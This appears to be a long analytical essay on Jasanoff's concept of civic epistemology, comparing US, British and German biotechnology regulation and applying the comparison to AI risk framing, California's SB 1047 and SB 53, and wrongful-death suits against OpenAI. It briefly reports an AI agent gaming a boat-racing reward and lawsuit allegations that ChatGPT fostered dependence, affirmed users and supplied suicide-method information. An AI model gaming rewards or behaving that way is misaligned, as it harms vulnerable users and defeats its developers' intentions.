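# Civic Epistemologies and National Differences in Framing AI Risk

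## What a civic epistemology is, and what counts as a structural risk from AI

A civic epistemology is a political community's settled way of producing, presenting, testing and using knowledge in public decisions, together with what its citizens expect of that process. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology studies at the Harvard Kennedy School, introduced the term in her book *Designs on Nature* (2005). She used it to help explain why the United States, Britain and Germany reached different decisions on biotechnology.

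Governments also disagree about which dangers from artificial intelligence matter, what would count as proof of them and who should act, even though they deal with many of the same models from the same few companies and their advisers read much of the same research. Civic epistemology is one of several possible explanations. It looks most promising for structural risks, which are harms that arise from how AI changes incentives, markets or the balance of power, because nobody can trace these harms to a broken machine or a malicious user.

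### Jasanoff's definition

Jasanoff has defined "civic epistemology" more than once. *Restoring reason* (Jasanoff, 2005) defines it as the mix of ways in which a society produces, presents, tests, verifies and uses knowledge in public. *Civic Epistemologies*, a short note on her website, refers instead to the "stylized, culturally specific ways" in which publics expect the state to do these things. A civic epistemology is therefore partly a practice and partly an expectation, and the two may not match. An agency may follow its procedures exactly and still fail to convince a public that expects a different kind of proof.

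Jasanoff's *Cosmopolitan Knowledge* (2011) uses climate science to distinguish agreement among scientists from public acceptance of their conclusions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, built an unusually inclusive scientific consensus, but Americans continued to argue about whether human activity was warming the earth.

Jasanoff places civic epistemology within political culture, which she defines in *In the democracies of DNA* (2005) as the systematic means by which a political community makes binding collective choices. She does not claim that everyone in a country reasons alike. In *Restoring reason*, she denies that a civic epistemology is a seamless way of knowing, and in a talk reported in the STEPS Centre's *SCIENCE, KNOWLEDGE, POWER & POLITICS*, she left open how to treat variation within states.

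### Five dimensions of comparison

Jasanoff lists five ways countries differ. The first is the style of public knowledge-making, meaning who presents the facts and in what setting. In the United States, interested parties usually generate the information and then challenge each other's versions in public, on the theory that open debate removes bias by exposing it. British practice has been more consensual, relying on people with a record of public service to vouch for the facts. German governments have often used parliamentary inquiry commissions (*Enquete-Kommissionen*), which include both scientists and politicians. One commission, appointed in 1987, endorsed the theory of human-caused warming in a 1990 report and recommended cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 30 percent by 2005. The cabinet reduced the target to 25 percent, but hardly anyone in German politics disputed the science.

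Accountability, the second dimension, concerns how officials and experts are held to answer for their claims. In the United States it is based on distrust and relies on the courts. In *Massachusetts v EPA* (2007), for example, the Supreme Court required the Environmental Protection Agency to explain why it had not regulated greenhouse gases. British accountability starts from trust and focuses on the people involved. After hackers released about 1,000 e-mails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia in 2009, a House of Commons committee examined the researchers' conduct but explicitly did not assess their science. It cleared the research unit's director and blamed sloppy institutional practices. German law secures more of this accountability in advance, by setting who sits on an advisory body and under what rules.

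Public demonstration means showing people something in a way they accept as proof. For the United States, Jasanoff lists the "socio-technical experiment", in which leaders win support by letting the public see that a policy or a machine works. For Britain, she lists common-sense empiricism, proof that anyone could in principle check by looking. A High Court judge took roughly this approach in 2007, when a citizen objected to the government's distribution of Al Gore's climate film to schools. He took evidence on specific claims, found nine errors and ordered guidance notes to flag them, but schools could still show the film. In Germany, people are persuaded more by a rationale that experts and representatives have worked out together.

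The basis of expertise is what makes someone count as an expert. Americans look for formal analytic method, and the British look for experience and service. Straßheim (2024), in *Civic Epistemologies and comparative analysis*, a comparison of British and German advice to government, adds that in Germany affiliation with the right institution is enough. These standards can conflict. The US National Research Council, reviewing climate assessments, criticised the German commission because parliament rather than scientific bodies had picked its experts. According to Jasanoff, the same selection by parliament made the commission's findings so hard to dislodge in Germany.

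The remaining dimension is objectivity, which an example may make clearer. Suppose a town has to decide whether a road junction is dangerous. It could hire an engineer to count cars, measure speeds and apply a formula that gives the same answer whoever runs it. This is close to the "view from nowhere", which Jasanoff associates with the United States. She borrows the phrase from the philosopher Thomas Nagel to describe an account free of anyone's interest or position. The town could instead send a respected resident to stand at the junction with the neighbours and report what they can all see. Jasanoff calls this British approach the "view from everywhere", a shared account in which some truths pass as self-evident. Or the town could convene the school, the shopkeepers, the cyclists, the bus company and the police, and treat as objective whatever report they can all sign. This is the German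 approach, for which Jasanoff uses nearly the same phrase, "views from everywhere", in *Designs on Nature*. According to Straßheim, the British version rests on common sense, while the German one adds up every institutional perspective that bears on the issue.

The American and British entries in the table are Jasanoff's own, from *Restoring reason*, which compares the two countries with India rather than Germany. The German entries paraphrase her climate chapter, her 2005 article on biotechnology and the passages of *Designs on Nature* that Straßheim cites.

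| Dimension | United States | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style of public knowledge-making | Pluralist; interest-based | Embodied; service-based | Consensus-building in bodies that include all relevant viewpoints |
| Accountability | Assumptions of distrust; legal | Assumptions of trust; relational | Rules set in law beforehand; through the legislature |
| Public demonstration | Socio-technical experiments | Common-sense empiricism | Expert rationales worked out jointly |
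| Objectivity | Analytic; view from nowhere | Negotiated; view from everywhere | Sum of all relevant institutional perspectives |
| Basis of expertise | Formal analytic methods | Experience | Institutional affiliation |

*Designs on Nature* also compares how visible expert bodies are in different countries. Straßheim quotes its description of a relatively "invisible sphere of expert decision-making" in Germany, where members of a committee set up by law can deliberate out of sight without losing authority. British advisers have to let the public witness what they do, and Americans prize transparency and open criticism.

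These entries are close to ideal types, as Jasanoff says of her climate cases, and they come from interpreting episodes rather than from measurement. The comparisons behind the five dimensions had mostly covered Western countries, as she also notes, so the entries can't simply be extended to China.

### How the concept differs from its neighbours

The term "civic epistemology" could easily become a grand name for something more familiar, such as national interest. The usual interest-based explanation of American climate scepticism is that the oil industry paid to spread doubt. Jasanoff accepts that the industry lobbied, but asks why so many people in Congress and among the public were receptive. Multinational companies spread their messages everywhere, and she sees no glaring difference between the United States and other Western countries in media coverage or public understanding of science.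 Her answer is that Americans expect contested claims to be tested in an adversarial process that a court or an agency brings to an end, and the IPCC's peer review offered no such process. This is plausible, but it does not rule out a simpler explanation, that lobbyists in Washington had better access to legislators than lobbyists elsewhere.

Regulatory style is more closely related to civic epistemology. It refers to how officials deal with those they regulate, for instance through central licences or local discretion, by strict rules or by negotiation. Davies (2021), in *Locating the ‘culture wars’ in laboratory animal research*, describes a case in which regulatory style and civic epistemology can be distinguished. In Britain, a central government unit licenses animal experiments, while authority over the animals' care is spread across many named roles. In the United States, a local committee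 gives permission, and the veterinarian holds most of the authority over care. Davies treats the power to permit and the authority to be believed as variables that can change independently, so knowing a country's licensing rules is not enough to work out whom a researcher has to convince. She still traces each country's combination to a civic epistemology, so in her account the two concepts remain connected.

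In *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy*, a proposal for a study of the United States, South Korea and Germany, Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling define sociotechnical imaginaries as imagined forms of social life and social order that centre on scientific or technological projects. An imaginary describes a future that people think is attainable and prescribes it as one worth attaining. The proposal presents the study of imaginaries as a shift from regulation, the subject of most earlier comparisons, to innovation.

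Its opening case shows the difference. In 2005 the South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-Suk turned out to have fabricated his results on human cloning and stem cells. One poll afterwards found that nearly 70 percent of South Koreans still wanted to give his team a second chance if it had the home-grown technology to produce cloned embryos. The question of proof was largely settled by then, but the hope of a national industry remained, and that hope is part of the imaginary. The distinction matters for AI because a government can be strict about evidence of harm and still be deeply committed to a future in which its country leads the field.

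### From ways of knowing to ways of framing

Framing means selecting what a problem is, what causes it and who should act on it. Jasanoff gives the example of two newspaper headlines from 1997, when a British widow won a legal fight over her dead husband's sperm. The *Daily Telegraph* announced that she could bear her husband's child, while the *Herald Tribune*, an international paper with an American outlook, reported her right to use her spouse's sperm. Jasanoff reads the British headline as a family story and the other as a story about a consumer's right. The headlines show that the same facts can support two accounts of what was at stake, though they are weak evidence about differences between the two nations.

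Civic epistemology affects framing through the methods that officials can safely use. In Jasanoff's account of the United States, opponents can easily take regulators to court, and regulators tend to prefer tools that look objective, such as quantitative risk assessment. These tools then influence which risks regulators notice, since a harm that nobody can quantify is hard to include in the analysis. Their preference for a certain kind of proof thus shapes how they define the problem. Jasanoff's labels for how the three countries defined the risks of biotechnology (as products, as a process, as a programme) are framings in this sense.

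### Four sources of AI risk

Writers on AI safety commonly sort the dangers by their source. Misalignment means a system pursues something other than what its developers intended. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an agent on a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle in a lagoon hitting the same targets, which earned more points than finishing the race. Misuse means a person turns a working system to a harmful end, as when a fraudster clones someone's voice to ask their parents for money. An accident is an unintended failure in ordinary use. In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona.

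Structural risk is the least intuitive of the four. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe gave the idea its standard form in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). They objected that dividing risks into accidents and misuse directs attention to the last step before the harm, when a machine fails or a person abuses it, and misses the conditions that made the harm likely. One of their examples is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's confidence that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike. If AI made submarines and mobile missile launchers much easier to find, each government would have more reason to fear losing its forces and to fire early in a crisis. The danger would exist even if every system worked as designed and no operator intended a war.

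The categories overlap, and the Uber crash shows how. An investigator can stop at the software, which failed to recognise a pedestrian in time. Zwetsloot and Dafoe go further back, to engineers who had disabled an emergency brake under pressure to make their car compare well with its rivals. The death is the same in both accounts, but the first leads to better software and the second to the terms on which companies compete. (The "systemic risk" of the EU AI Act is something else again: a legal category for risks from the most capable general-purpose models. A structural harm may or may not fall under it.)

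### Why structural risk leaves more to framing

When a product is faulty, there is an object to test, an injured person, a manufacturer and usually a moment when things went wrong, and these settle much of how the risk is framed. American, British and German officials may disagree about how strict to be, but they can examine the same brake. Agreeing on the physical cause does not always settle who is responsible. Jasanoff recounts that after the Bhopal gas disaster of 1984, everyone knew that escaping gas had killed people, but twenty years later people were still arguing about whether to blame a saboteur, a company, a state or the world economy. A structural risk from AI often lacks even an agreed physical cause.

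In the deterrence case, the problem could be the detection technology, the arms race that funds it, or the absence of a treaty. Responsibility might fall on AI developers, defence ministries or diplomats. No laboratory test would decide between these descriptions, and decisive evidence would come only with a war. When the facts settle so little, habits of judging evidence can matter more. If Jasanoff's entries carry over to AI, an American agency would look for a measurable injury that could stand up in court, British officials would want the judgement of trusted people who had seen the evidence for themselves, and German officials would want a position that all the affected institutions had agreed. All three could overlook the same structural harm, for different reasons.

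This argument has limits. Some structural harms can be measured, in wages or market shares, although people can accept the figures and still dispute whether they amount to a harm or who caused it. A loosely defined problem also gives interests, not just habits of reasoning, more room to shape how it is framed. A government with a large AI industry has an obvious motive to call a danger speculative, whatever its citizens regard as proof.

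Little published work appears to apply civic epistemology to AI. Most conclusions about AI therefore have to rest on inference from laws, official reports and the conduct of governments, so they are less secure than Jasanoff's conclusions about biotechnology.

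## Biotechnology in the United States, Britain and Germany: the original comparison

Jasanoff based her account of national differences largely on two fields, genetically modified (GM) crops and research on human embryos. A GM crop is a plant whose genes scientists have altered in the laboratory, for instance to make it survive a weedkiller. In the early 2000s the United States was the most welcoming of her three countries to GM crops and Britain the least. In embryo research Britain was the most permissive, while the American president refused federal money for much of the new work. Germany was cautious about both. If each country has a settled way of judging new technology, Jasanoff's account needs to explain why the countries ranked differently in the two fields.

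### GM crops

American policy took shape after the government lost a court case. Two University of California scientists had asked to field-test a bacterium engineered to protect plants from frost. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funds biomedical research, had supervised laboratory work of this kind since the 1970s. Its advisers unanimously judged the test safe, but a federal appeals court blocked it because the NIH had not properly assessed the environmental impact. Jasanoff recounts in *Product, process, or programme* (1995) how such episodes forced the government to settle who was responsible for biotechnology once it left the laboratory.

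In 1986 the White House issued the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which relied on existing laws instead of asking Congress for a new one. *Governing Agricultural Biotechnologies in the United States, the United Kingdom, and Germany* (Ely, Friedrich and colleagues, 2022) describes the division of work: the Department of Agriculture handled GM plants under a law on plant pests, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) handled crops that produce their own insecticide under its pesticide law, and the Food and Drug Administration invited companies to submit foods for voluntary review. An EPA scientist complained to the researchers in 2004 about trying to "fit a square peg into a round hole", since Congress had written the pesticide law for chemicals.

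American officials reasoned that genetic engineering extended older ways of breeding plants and posed no special danger. In 1989 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, concluded that regulators should look at the traits of the finished organism rather than how it was made. Jasanoff points out in her 1995 chapter that the committee dwelt on what scientists already knew about genetic engineering and discussed no social or political issues. In her 2005 article she argues that officials used the authority of science to quell controversy before it could spread. She does not think Americans had grown tired of worrying about risk. By 2000 the United States had almost three quarters of the world's GM crop acreage.

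British policy was also fairly permissive at first, although the government's experts worried more than American ones about large-scale planting. In 1990 Parliament passed a law that covered GM organisms as such. The government then gave a seat on its new advisory committee to Julie Hill of the Green Alliance, an environmental lobby group, which was unusual in a system that normally excluded campaigners.

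In 1996 the British public learned that BSE, or "mad cow disease", could pass from cattle to people. Experts advising the agriculture ministry had predicted that it would not, and had concealed their uncertainty. Ely and colleagues note that unlabelled GM ingredients appeared in British supermarkets the same year. Officials were therefore asking people to trust their judgement about GM food just after they had misjudged the safety of beef. Large numbers of consumers rejected GM food.

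The government responded by rebuilding its advisory bodies. It set up a Food Standards Agency in 2000 under an experienced scientist, with a consumer representative as his deputy. It also created a broad commission on agricultural biotechnology, which recommended farm-scale trials of GM crops and a nationwide public debate, called *GM Nation?*. Shortly after the debate, ministers approved one weedkiller-resistant maize and refused two other crops. Before this first approval, the companies had faced a much longer public discussion of what scientists did not know than they had in America.

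Germany had no comparable public outcry. Its parliament had passed a Genetic Engineering Act in 1990, after a court in the state of Hesse ruled that industrial use of the technology needed specific legislation. In June 2004 parliament added strict farming rules that limited the land available for GM crops, set up a national register of where they grew, and made farmers pay damages if their GM plants contaminated a neighbour's field. One member of parliament said that nobody wanted altered foods to "sneak onto our grocery shelves".

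The law was less restrictive than it sounds. Ely and colleagues, who date the register to 2005, observe that that year's changes also made it possible for farmers to plant an insect-resistant maize. Before the law, GM planting was not fully public. A month before the vote, vandals destroyed a research plot in Saxony-Anhalt, and the state authorities revealed that GM crops were growing in secret on 29 plots around the country.

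### Embryo research

British law on embryos goes back to a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock, which proposed letting scientists experiment on human embryos for up to fourteen days. At about that point the primitive streak appears, a thickened line of cells that is the precursor of the central nervous system. Most biologists thought development was continuous, with no natural boundary, but Jasanoff (2008), in *Trading Uncertainties*, argues that the streak worked as a boundary because laypeople, politicians and philosophers could all understand it and agree that it was there. Parliament wrote the limit into law in 1990 and created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which licenses every fertility clinic and every laboratory that uses embryos. In January 2001 the House of Lords voted overwhelmingly to let scientists create embryos for research.

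Germany also legislated in 1990 but took the opposite approach to Britain. Its Constitutional Court had held that an embryo has full human dignity from the moment egg and sperm fuse. Under the new law, doctors who fertilise eggs outside the body (in vitro fertilisation) may create at most three embryos, and must implant all of them in the woman who supplied the eggs. This leaves no spare embryos to freeze and no disputes over who owns them. Embryonic stem cells, which come from very early embryos and can grow into many kinds of tissue, were a harder case. In 2002 the German parliament let researchers import these cells if they had been created abroad before a fixed date. German scientists could then work with the cells without anyone destroying more embryos to supply them.

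American policy treated private clinics and federally funded research differently. Private clinics offered IVF almost without regulation, and many advertised that parents could choose the sex of their child. But in August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding to research on stem cells that already existed. When the House of Representatives voted 238 to 194 in May 2005 to extend funding to research using spare IVF embryos, Bush promised to veto the bill.

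### One pattern per country

Jasanoff examines what happens when biotechnology produces something that does not fit existing categories, instead of looking for consistency in how much each country permits. A frozen embryo is not clearly a person or property, and a maize plant with a bacterial gene is not clearly natural or manufactured. She calls such things "monsters" and compares who decides about them and at what stage.

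In the United States, companies and clinics usually go ahead, and the courts deal with complaints afterwards. The British state lets innovation proceed under central supervision and leaves doubtful cases to expert bodies. German legislators try to settle the matter beforehand, with rules that prevent ambiguous things from existing or at least require them to be recorded. On this reading, the ban on spare embryos and the crop register are two uses of the same method. Jasanoff sums up the comparison in a table of "national strategies of normalization", or ways of giving new and unsettling things an accepted place. The version below adds row headings and rewords some entries.

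| | United States | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of "monsters" | Encouraged | Permitted | Forbidden |
| What regulates innovation | The market | Experts | The law |
| Where norms are set | In many places | Centrally | Centrally |
| How controversies end | One side wins outright | By consensus | By reasoning from principles |
| Who holds decision-makers to account | Courts | Parliament and the administration | The legislature |

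Britain is the hardest of the three countries to classify, since its public accepted embryo research but rejected GM food. Jasanoff argues that both decisions came from the same civic epistemology, in which the British rely on trusted people and visible evidence. On embryo research, Warnock's committee had a respected chair and drew a visible line at the primitive streak. On GM food, the officials who vouched for it had recently been wrong about the safety of beef, and they had nothing as simple as the primitive streak to point to.

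Her comparison of abortion law supports a similar point from the other direction, since looking only at outcomes would miss most of the differences between the countries. At the time she wrote, women in all three could obtain an abortion in the early months of pregnancy, but on different legal grounds. American courts treated abortion as a constitutional liberty. British law left it to two doctors to judge the effects on the woman and her family, and German law kept abortion a crime, with exceptions for women who had gone through counselling.

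The rankings are rough. In 2005 Jasanoff placed Germany "somewhere between" the other two on GM crops, and in 2008 she called it perhaps the most cautious of Europe's leading powers in both fields. Her argument depends more on the countries' reasons and procedures than on their ranking, but the reasons and procedures take more interpretation to establish.

### Product, process and programme

Jasanoff compared how the countries defined the problem as well as what they decided. Her 1995 chapter distinguishes three kinds of risk that critics saw in biotechnology. Physical risks are harms to health or the environment. Social risks include the loss of family farms and economic disruption in poor countries. The political risk is that citizens lose control over technologies that only experts understand.

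Suppose two maize plants resist the same weedkiller, one through ordinary breeding and the other through an inserted gene. Under the American product framing, a regulator considers only the physical risks of the finished plants, and treats them alike if they do the same thing. Under the British process framing, inserting the gene is itself a reason for special scrutiny, because the technique is new and may have effects that nobody has anticipated. This framing also leaves more room for social concerns. The German programme framing covers the whole undertaking, including the ties between the state, science and industry that produced the plant, and the danger that such an alliance could abuse its power. In later work, Jasanoff clarifies that Germany shared Britain's process framing and added the political concern to it.

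She explains these framings by more than habits of proof. Eminent molecular biologists in the United States presented genetic engineering as precise and predictable, which suited governments that already preferred markets to regulation. The British state had a reason to be careful because it runs the National Health Service, which treats people injured by failed innovations. Germans remembered how earlier regimes had abused science, and after the war they put great weight on the rule of law. In *Trading Uncertainties*, civic epistemology is only the third of three elements that shape regulation, after the balance between state and market and the way experts advise government. In her cases, the three usually favor the same kind of regulation, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

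Germans were not always suspicious of biotechnology either. *In the engine of industry* (Bud, 1995) shows that West Germany was the main centre of enthusiasm for it in Europe in the 1970s. The research ministry and the chemical industry promoted biotechnology as a cleaner successor to chemical production, and hoped it would answer the environmental movement's complaints. This fits a programme framing in one sense, since the state and industry were working together. It also suggests that the framing is a better guide to what Germans argued about than to which side they took.

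### The stem-cell exception

The restriction on federal stem-cell funding is hard to reconcile with a theory in which the United States lets the market decide. *Citizens At Risk* (Jasanoff, 2002) attributed it to the abortion politics of the Republican right. Three years later, Jasanoff denied that it was an anomaly. Most Democrats and some prominent Republicans, among them Ronald Reagan's widow, wanted looser rules, so American society had not turned against taking risks. Bush had lost the popular vote in his first election and won the second narrowly, and he needed anti-abortion voters. In Jasanoff's description, he sold them the protection of "life" as a political commodity, so the laws of the market still applied, but to electoral politics.

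This second treatment makes the theory too easy to confirm. It counts permitting a technology as regulation by the market, and a president's restriction of one as marketing to voters. "Market" refers to commerce in the first case and to competition for votes in the second. Politicians also compete for votes in Britain and Germany, so the second meaning does not distinguish the United States from them.

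This explanation also falls short of a standard that Jasanoff sets for others. In *Technological Risk and Cultures of Rationality*, she objects that rival theories are ad hoc because they explain one national deviation by economics, the next by history and a third by adversarial politics. One president's electoral calculations are another such separate reason. She acknowledges in the same chapter that many scholars regard political culture as merely what is left over when other explanations have failed.

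A better defence is that Bush's policy concerned public money, and private clinics carried on with little regulation, so most of the field still followed the American pattern. But the House of Representatives had also voted in July 2001 to ban all human cloning, including cloning for medical treatment. That ban would have prohibited the research itself, whoever paid for it.

Jasanoff's 2008 version is more useful because it limits the theory in a way that can be tested. Scepticism about biotechnology broke out in the United States, she writes, mainly in "contexts that were already scripted for political conflict". Stem cells became part of the long quarrel between religious conservatives and secular liberals, and the organic farming lobby drew on existing opposition to industrial agriculture to keep GM products from carrying the "organic" label. In other contexts, the authority of science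 prevailed. The test works only if someone lists the old quarrels before looking at the outcome, because otherwise every failed prediction can be blamed on some earlier conflict.

The British explanation needs the same caution. If the public had come to accept GM crops, an analyst could have cited the farm-scale trials as the visible proof that persuaded them.

### Labels, Brexit and changing framings

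Americans may have seemed relaxed about GM food partly for the mundane reason that they could not tell when they were eating it. *Regulatory diversity* (2006), Erik Millstone's review of *Designs on Nature*, points to the 1997 European rule that required labels on GM food. Until then, manufacturers had been willing to use GM ingredients and shops to stock them. When shoppers indicated that they would not buy the labelled products, retailers refused to carry them. American shoppers had no such labels. According to Millstone, an unpublished Food and Drug Administration survey found that about 74 percent of Americans wanted them, and in another survey, from 2000, 57 percent said they would be less likely to buy food that carried one.

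This does not refute Jasanoff's account, because the fact that Europe required labels and the United States did not still needs an explanation. A GM label shows how a food was made, and regulators are more likely to think that worth knowing if they already believe the process matters. But the surveys suggest that American officials held the product framing more than American citizens did, which is a problem for a concept that includes what citizens expect.

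Ely and colleagues tested how well the three framings had lasted, using laws, official documents and 57 interviews to follow policy from 1986 to January 2021. They found that American regulators had largely kept the product approach. For example, the Department of Agriculture let companies sell a non-browning mushroom without any oversight, although its developers had used gene editing, a newer technique that changes DNA at a chosen spot. The main departure was a 2016 federal labelling law, which defines "bioengineered" food partly by how it is made but did not change safety approval.

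Britain moved further. In January 2021, a week after the Brexit transition period ended, the government proposed to stop regulating gene-edited organisms as GM if traditional breeding could have produced them. That is close to the American position, and it suggests that Britain's process framing had depended partly on European law. Ely and colleagues explain such shifts by "opportunity structures", the legal and political openings that allow people to argue about a technology. Brexit was one opening, and the Vermont campaign that preceded the federal labelling law created another. Their findings support Jasanoff's account of the United States and weaken any claim that a country's framing is permanent. They also imply that laws a country chose freely are better evidence of its civic epistemology than laws it inherited or had to adopt.

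### What to expect for AI

The expectations below are inferences from Jasanoff's biotechnology studies, which make no forecasts about AI. They are weaker than true predictions because anyone writing them in 2026 already knows roughly what the three governments have done. They can still be wrong, and each comes with a result that would count against it.

In the United States, officials are likely to apply existing laws to particular AI products and uses, and to avoid a general law on how companies develop AI. Leading AI researchers will probably have a large say in defining the danger, and disputes will probably end up in court after someone has suffered harm. According to *Citizens At Risk*, Americans also attend more to short-term and personal risks than to collective ones, so structural risks will probably get little official attention until somebody can quantify them or point to people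 they have injured. A federal licence for training powerful models, adopted before any such injury, would contradict this prediction. Strict AI rules on child protection or political speech would not, because Americans have long argued about both subjects.

British ministers can be expected to give the central role to an expert body with respected leaders and wide discretion, and to put off detailed legislation. That body will probably try to show the dangers in ways that outsiders can follow, which favours risks that appear in a test over structural ones that do not. The public will probably accept this as long as the experts seem reliable. If the experts turn out to have been wrong or secretive about something serious, trust is likely to fall sharply, and new institutions and wider consultation are likely to follow, as they did after BSE. These expectations would be wrong if Parliament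 passed a detailed code of permitted and forbidden AI without such a loss of trust, or if a serious expert failure changed nothing.

The comparison suggests that Germany will legislate in advance, with defined categories, registers and rules on who pays for damage, worked out in bodies that include all the affected interests. German politicians should also be more willing than American or British ones to treat structural risk as a proper subject for regulation, because the programme framing already includes the question of who gains power when the state, science and industry work together. These predictions would be weakened if German governments pressed for broad exemptions and case-by-case discretion, or if the German debate remained focused on faulty products. Much of the AI law that applies in Germany comes from the European Union, so the positions German governments take while negotiating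 it are better evidence than the final text.

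## The United States: state bills, lawsuits and a voluntary accord

By December 2026, Congress had passed no general law on how companies develop AI. Rules came from state legislatures, courts and presidents, who often worked against one another. If Jasanoff's account of biotechnology also applies to AI, we would expect Americans to leave most decisions to the market, let credentialed experts argue about the danger in public, and go to court once someone has suffered harm. California came closest to departing from this pattern in 2024, when its legislature voted to regulate the most capable models before any had caused a disaster.

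### California's "critical harm"

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost over $100 million. Probably no model then on sale reached these thresholds. The bill's main concept was "critical harm", and the final version covered four kinds. The first was mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that someone made or used with a model's help. The second was mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from an attack on critical infrastructure that a model carried out or gave precise instructions for. The third was harm on the same scale by a model acting with little human supervision, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The fourth was any other grave harm to public safety of comparable severity.

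The definition fits misuse and misalignment well, but it leaves out most structural harm. Suppose a hundred companies replace their clerks with AI and a region loses $500 million in wages. The loss is large enough and measurable, but it involves no weapon, cyberattack or crime. American legislators wanted an event they could trace to a particular model, so structural risks would be hard to cover even if they were easy to quantify.

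The bill would have required developers to write a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In August 2024 Wiener softened the enforcement, after Anthropic, the developer of Claude, asked legislators to rely more on deterrence. The state attorney general would mostly have had to wait for actual harm or an imminent threat before seeking penalties, so a bill meant to prevent disasters had come to rely more on penalties afterwards.

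Leading AI researchers disagreed about the bill. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell wrote a letter supporting it with the law professor Lawrence Lessig. They called it the bare minimum, and complained that AI systems capable of catastrophe faced fewer rules than sandwich shops. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued against it in *Fortune*. She thought it would punish developers for what other people did with their models, and that the shutdown requirement would discourage companies from releasing the open models that academic researchers depend on. A group of California academics signed a letter with similar objections.

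This was an adversarial contest of the American kind. Such contests can make it hard to reach a conclusion, according to *The Discontents of Truth & Trust in 21st Century America* (Jasanoff, 2022). The two camps had equally good credentials, and neither could determine by experiment how likely a catastrophe was. Governor Gavin Newsom ended the contest by vetoing the bill on 29 September 2024.

In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

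The second objection resembles the American product framing of GM crops. Newsom wanted to judge an AI system by what it does and where it is used. SB 1047 started from how much computation went into making it, which is closer to a process framing. The parallel is imperfect, because the bill's supporters treated computation as a rough sign of what a model could do, not as a danger in itself. Newsom also had an economic reason to be wary, since 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were, according to his veto message, in California. The veto alone is not enough to tell whether he was following a habit of reasoning or protecting an industry.

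### What SB 53 kept

Newsom asked Li and other experts to advise on a replacement. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, report incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. Wiener used much of this in SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, in force from 2026 |
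|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for companies with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Harm it aims to prevent | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | No general ban; large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it |
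| Full shutdown | Required | Dropped |
| Yearly outside audit | Required | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |

SB 53 therefore relies mainly on disclosure. Companies decide how to manage the danger, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for a violation, such as failing to publish or follow their plans. The law is much less strict than the vetoed bill, but it still regulates how companies develop AI, and California adopted it before a frontier model had caused a catastrophe. This counts against the expectation that American officials would avoid such laws. The words "single incident" also exclude most structural harms more clearly than SB 1047 did, because wages and market power usually shift through thousands of separate decisions.

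### Chatbots as defective products

While California was debating catastrophic risks from AI, families were suing over individual deaths. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that year. According to K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT fostered emotional dependence, gave him information about suicide methods and lacked adequate safeguards.

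The Raines rely partly on strict product liability, under which a manufacturer can owe damages for a defective product even without being careless. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they argue that ChatGPT was defective because it did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. A court has to decide whether a chatbot is a product, whether its design was defective and whether the defect caused the death.

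Lawyers have to describe the danger in a way that fits these questions. In a petition attached to San Francisco County Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers blame design features including a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, a tendency to affirm whatever users feel, and constant availability that can replace human relationships. One could also describe the problem as structural, since companies competing for attention have reason to build chatbots that are hard to leave, but in a lawsuit it becomes a set of choices made by one manufacturer.

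When Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group, announced three more suits against OpenAI in October, a lawyer on two of them said they showed that "the AI arms race must be stopped". The claims in the suits include product liability, negligence and wrongful death. A judge can order one company to pay, and perhaps to change its design, but has no obvious way to stop a race between companies.

OpenAI contests almost every step of the plaintiffs' argument. The Hindustan Times article *From murders to suicides* reports that in the Raine case the company has blamed Adam's own "misuse" of ChatGPT. In October 2026 it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

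An earlier case against another chatbot company, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, did not resolve that question. K&L Gates says that at an early stage of the case the judge treated the chatbot app as a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question remained open. The parties settled before the court reached the merits.

*Raine v. OpenAI* has moved slowly. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped it with eleven other California cases and halted all twelve until a coordinating trial judge took over. OpenAI supported the grouping and Adam's father opposed it. In October, Tech Justice Law expected its new suits to join the same proceeding. Courts may be the main way Americans hold companies to account, but by the end of 2026, more than a year after the Raines sued, no court appears to have ruled on whether ChatGPT was defective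 or caused Adam's death. No trial date seems to have been announced either.

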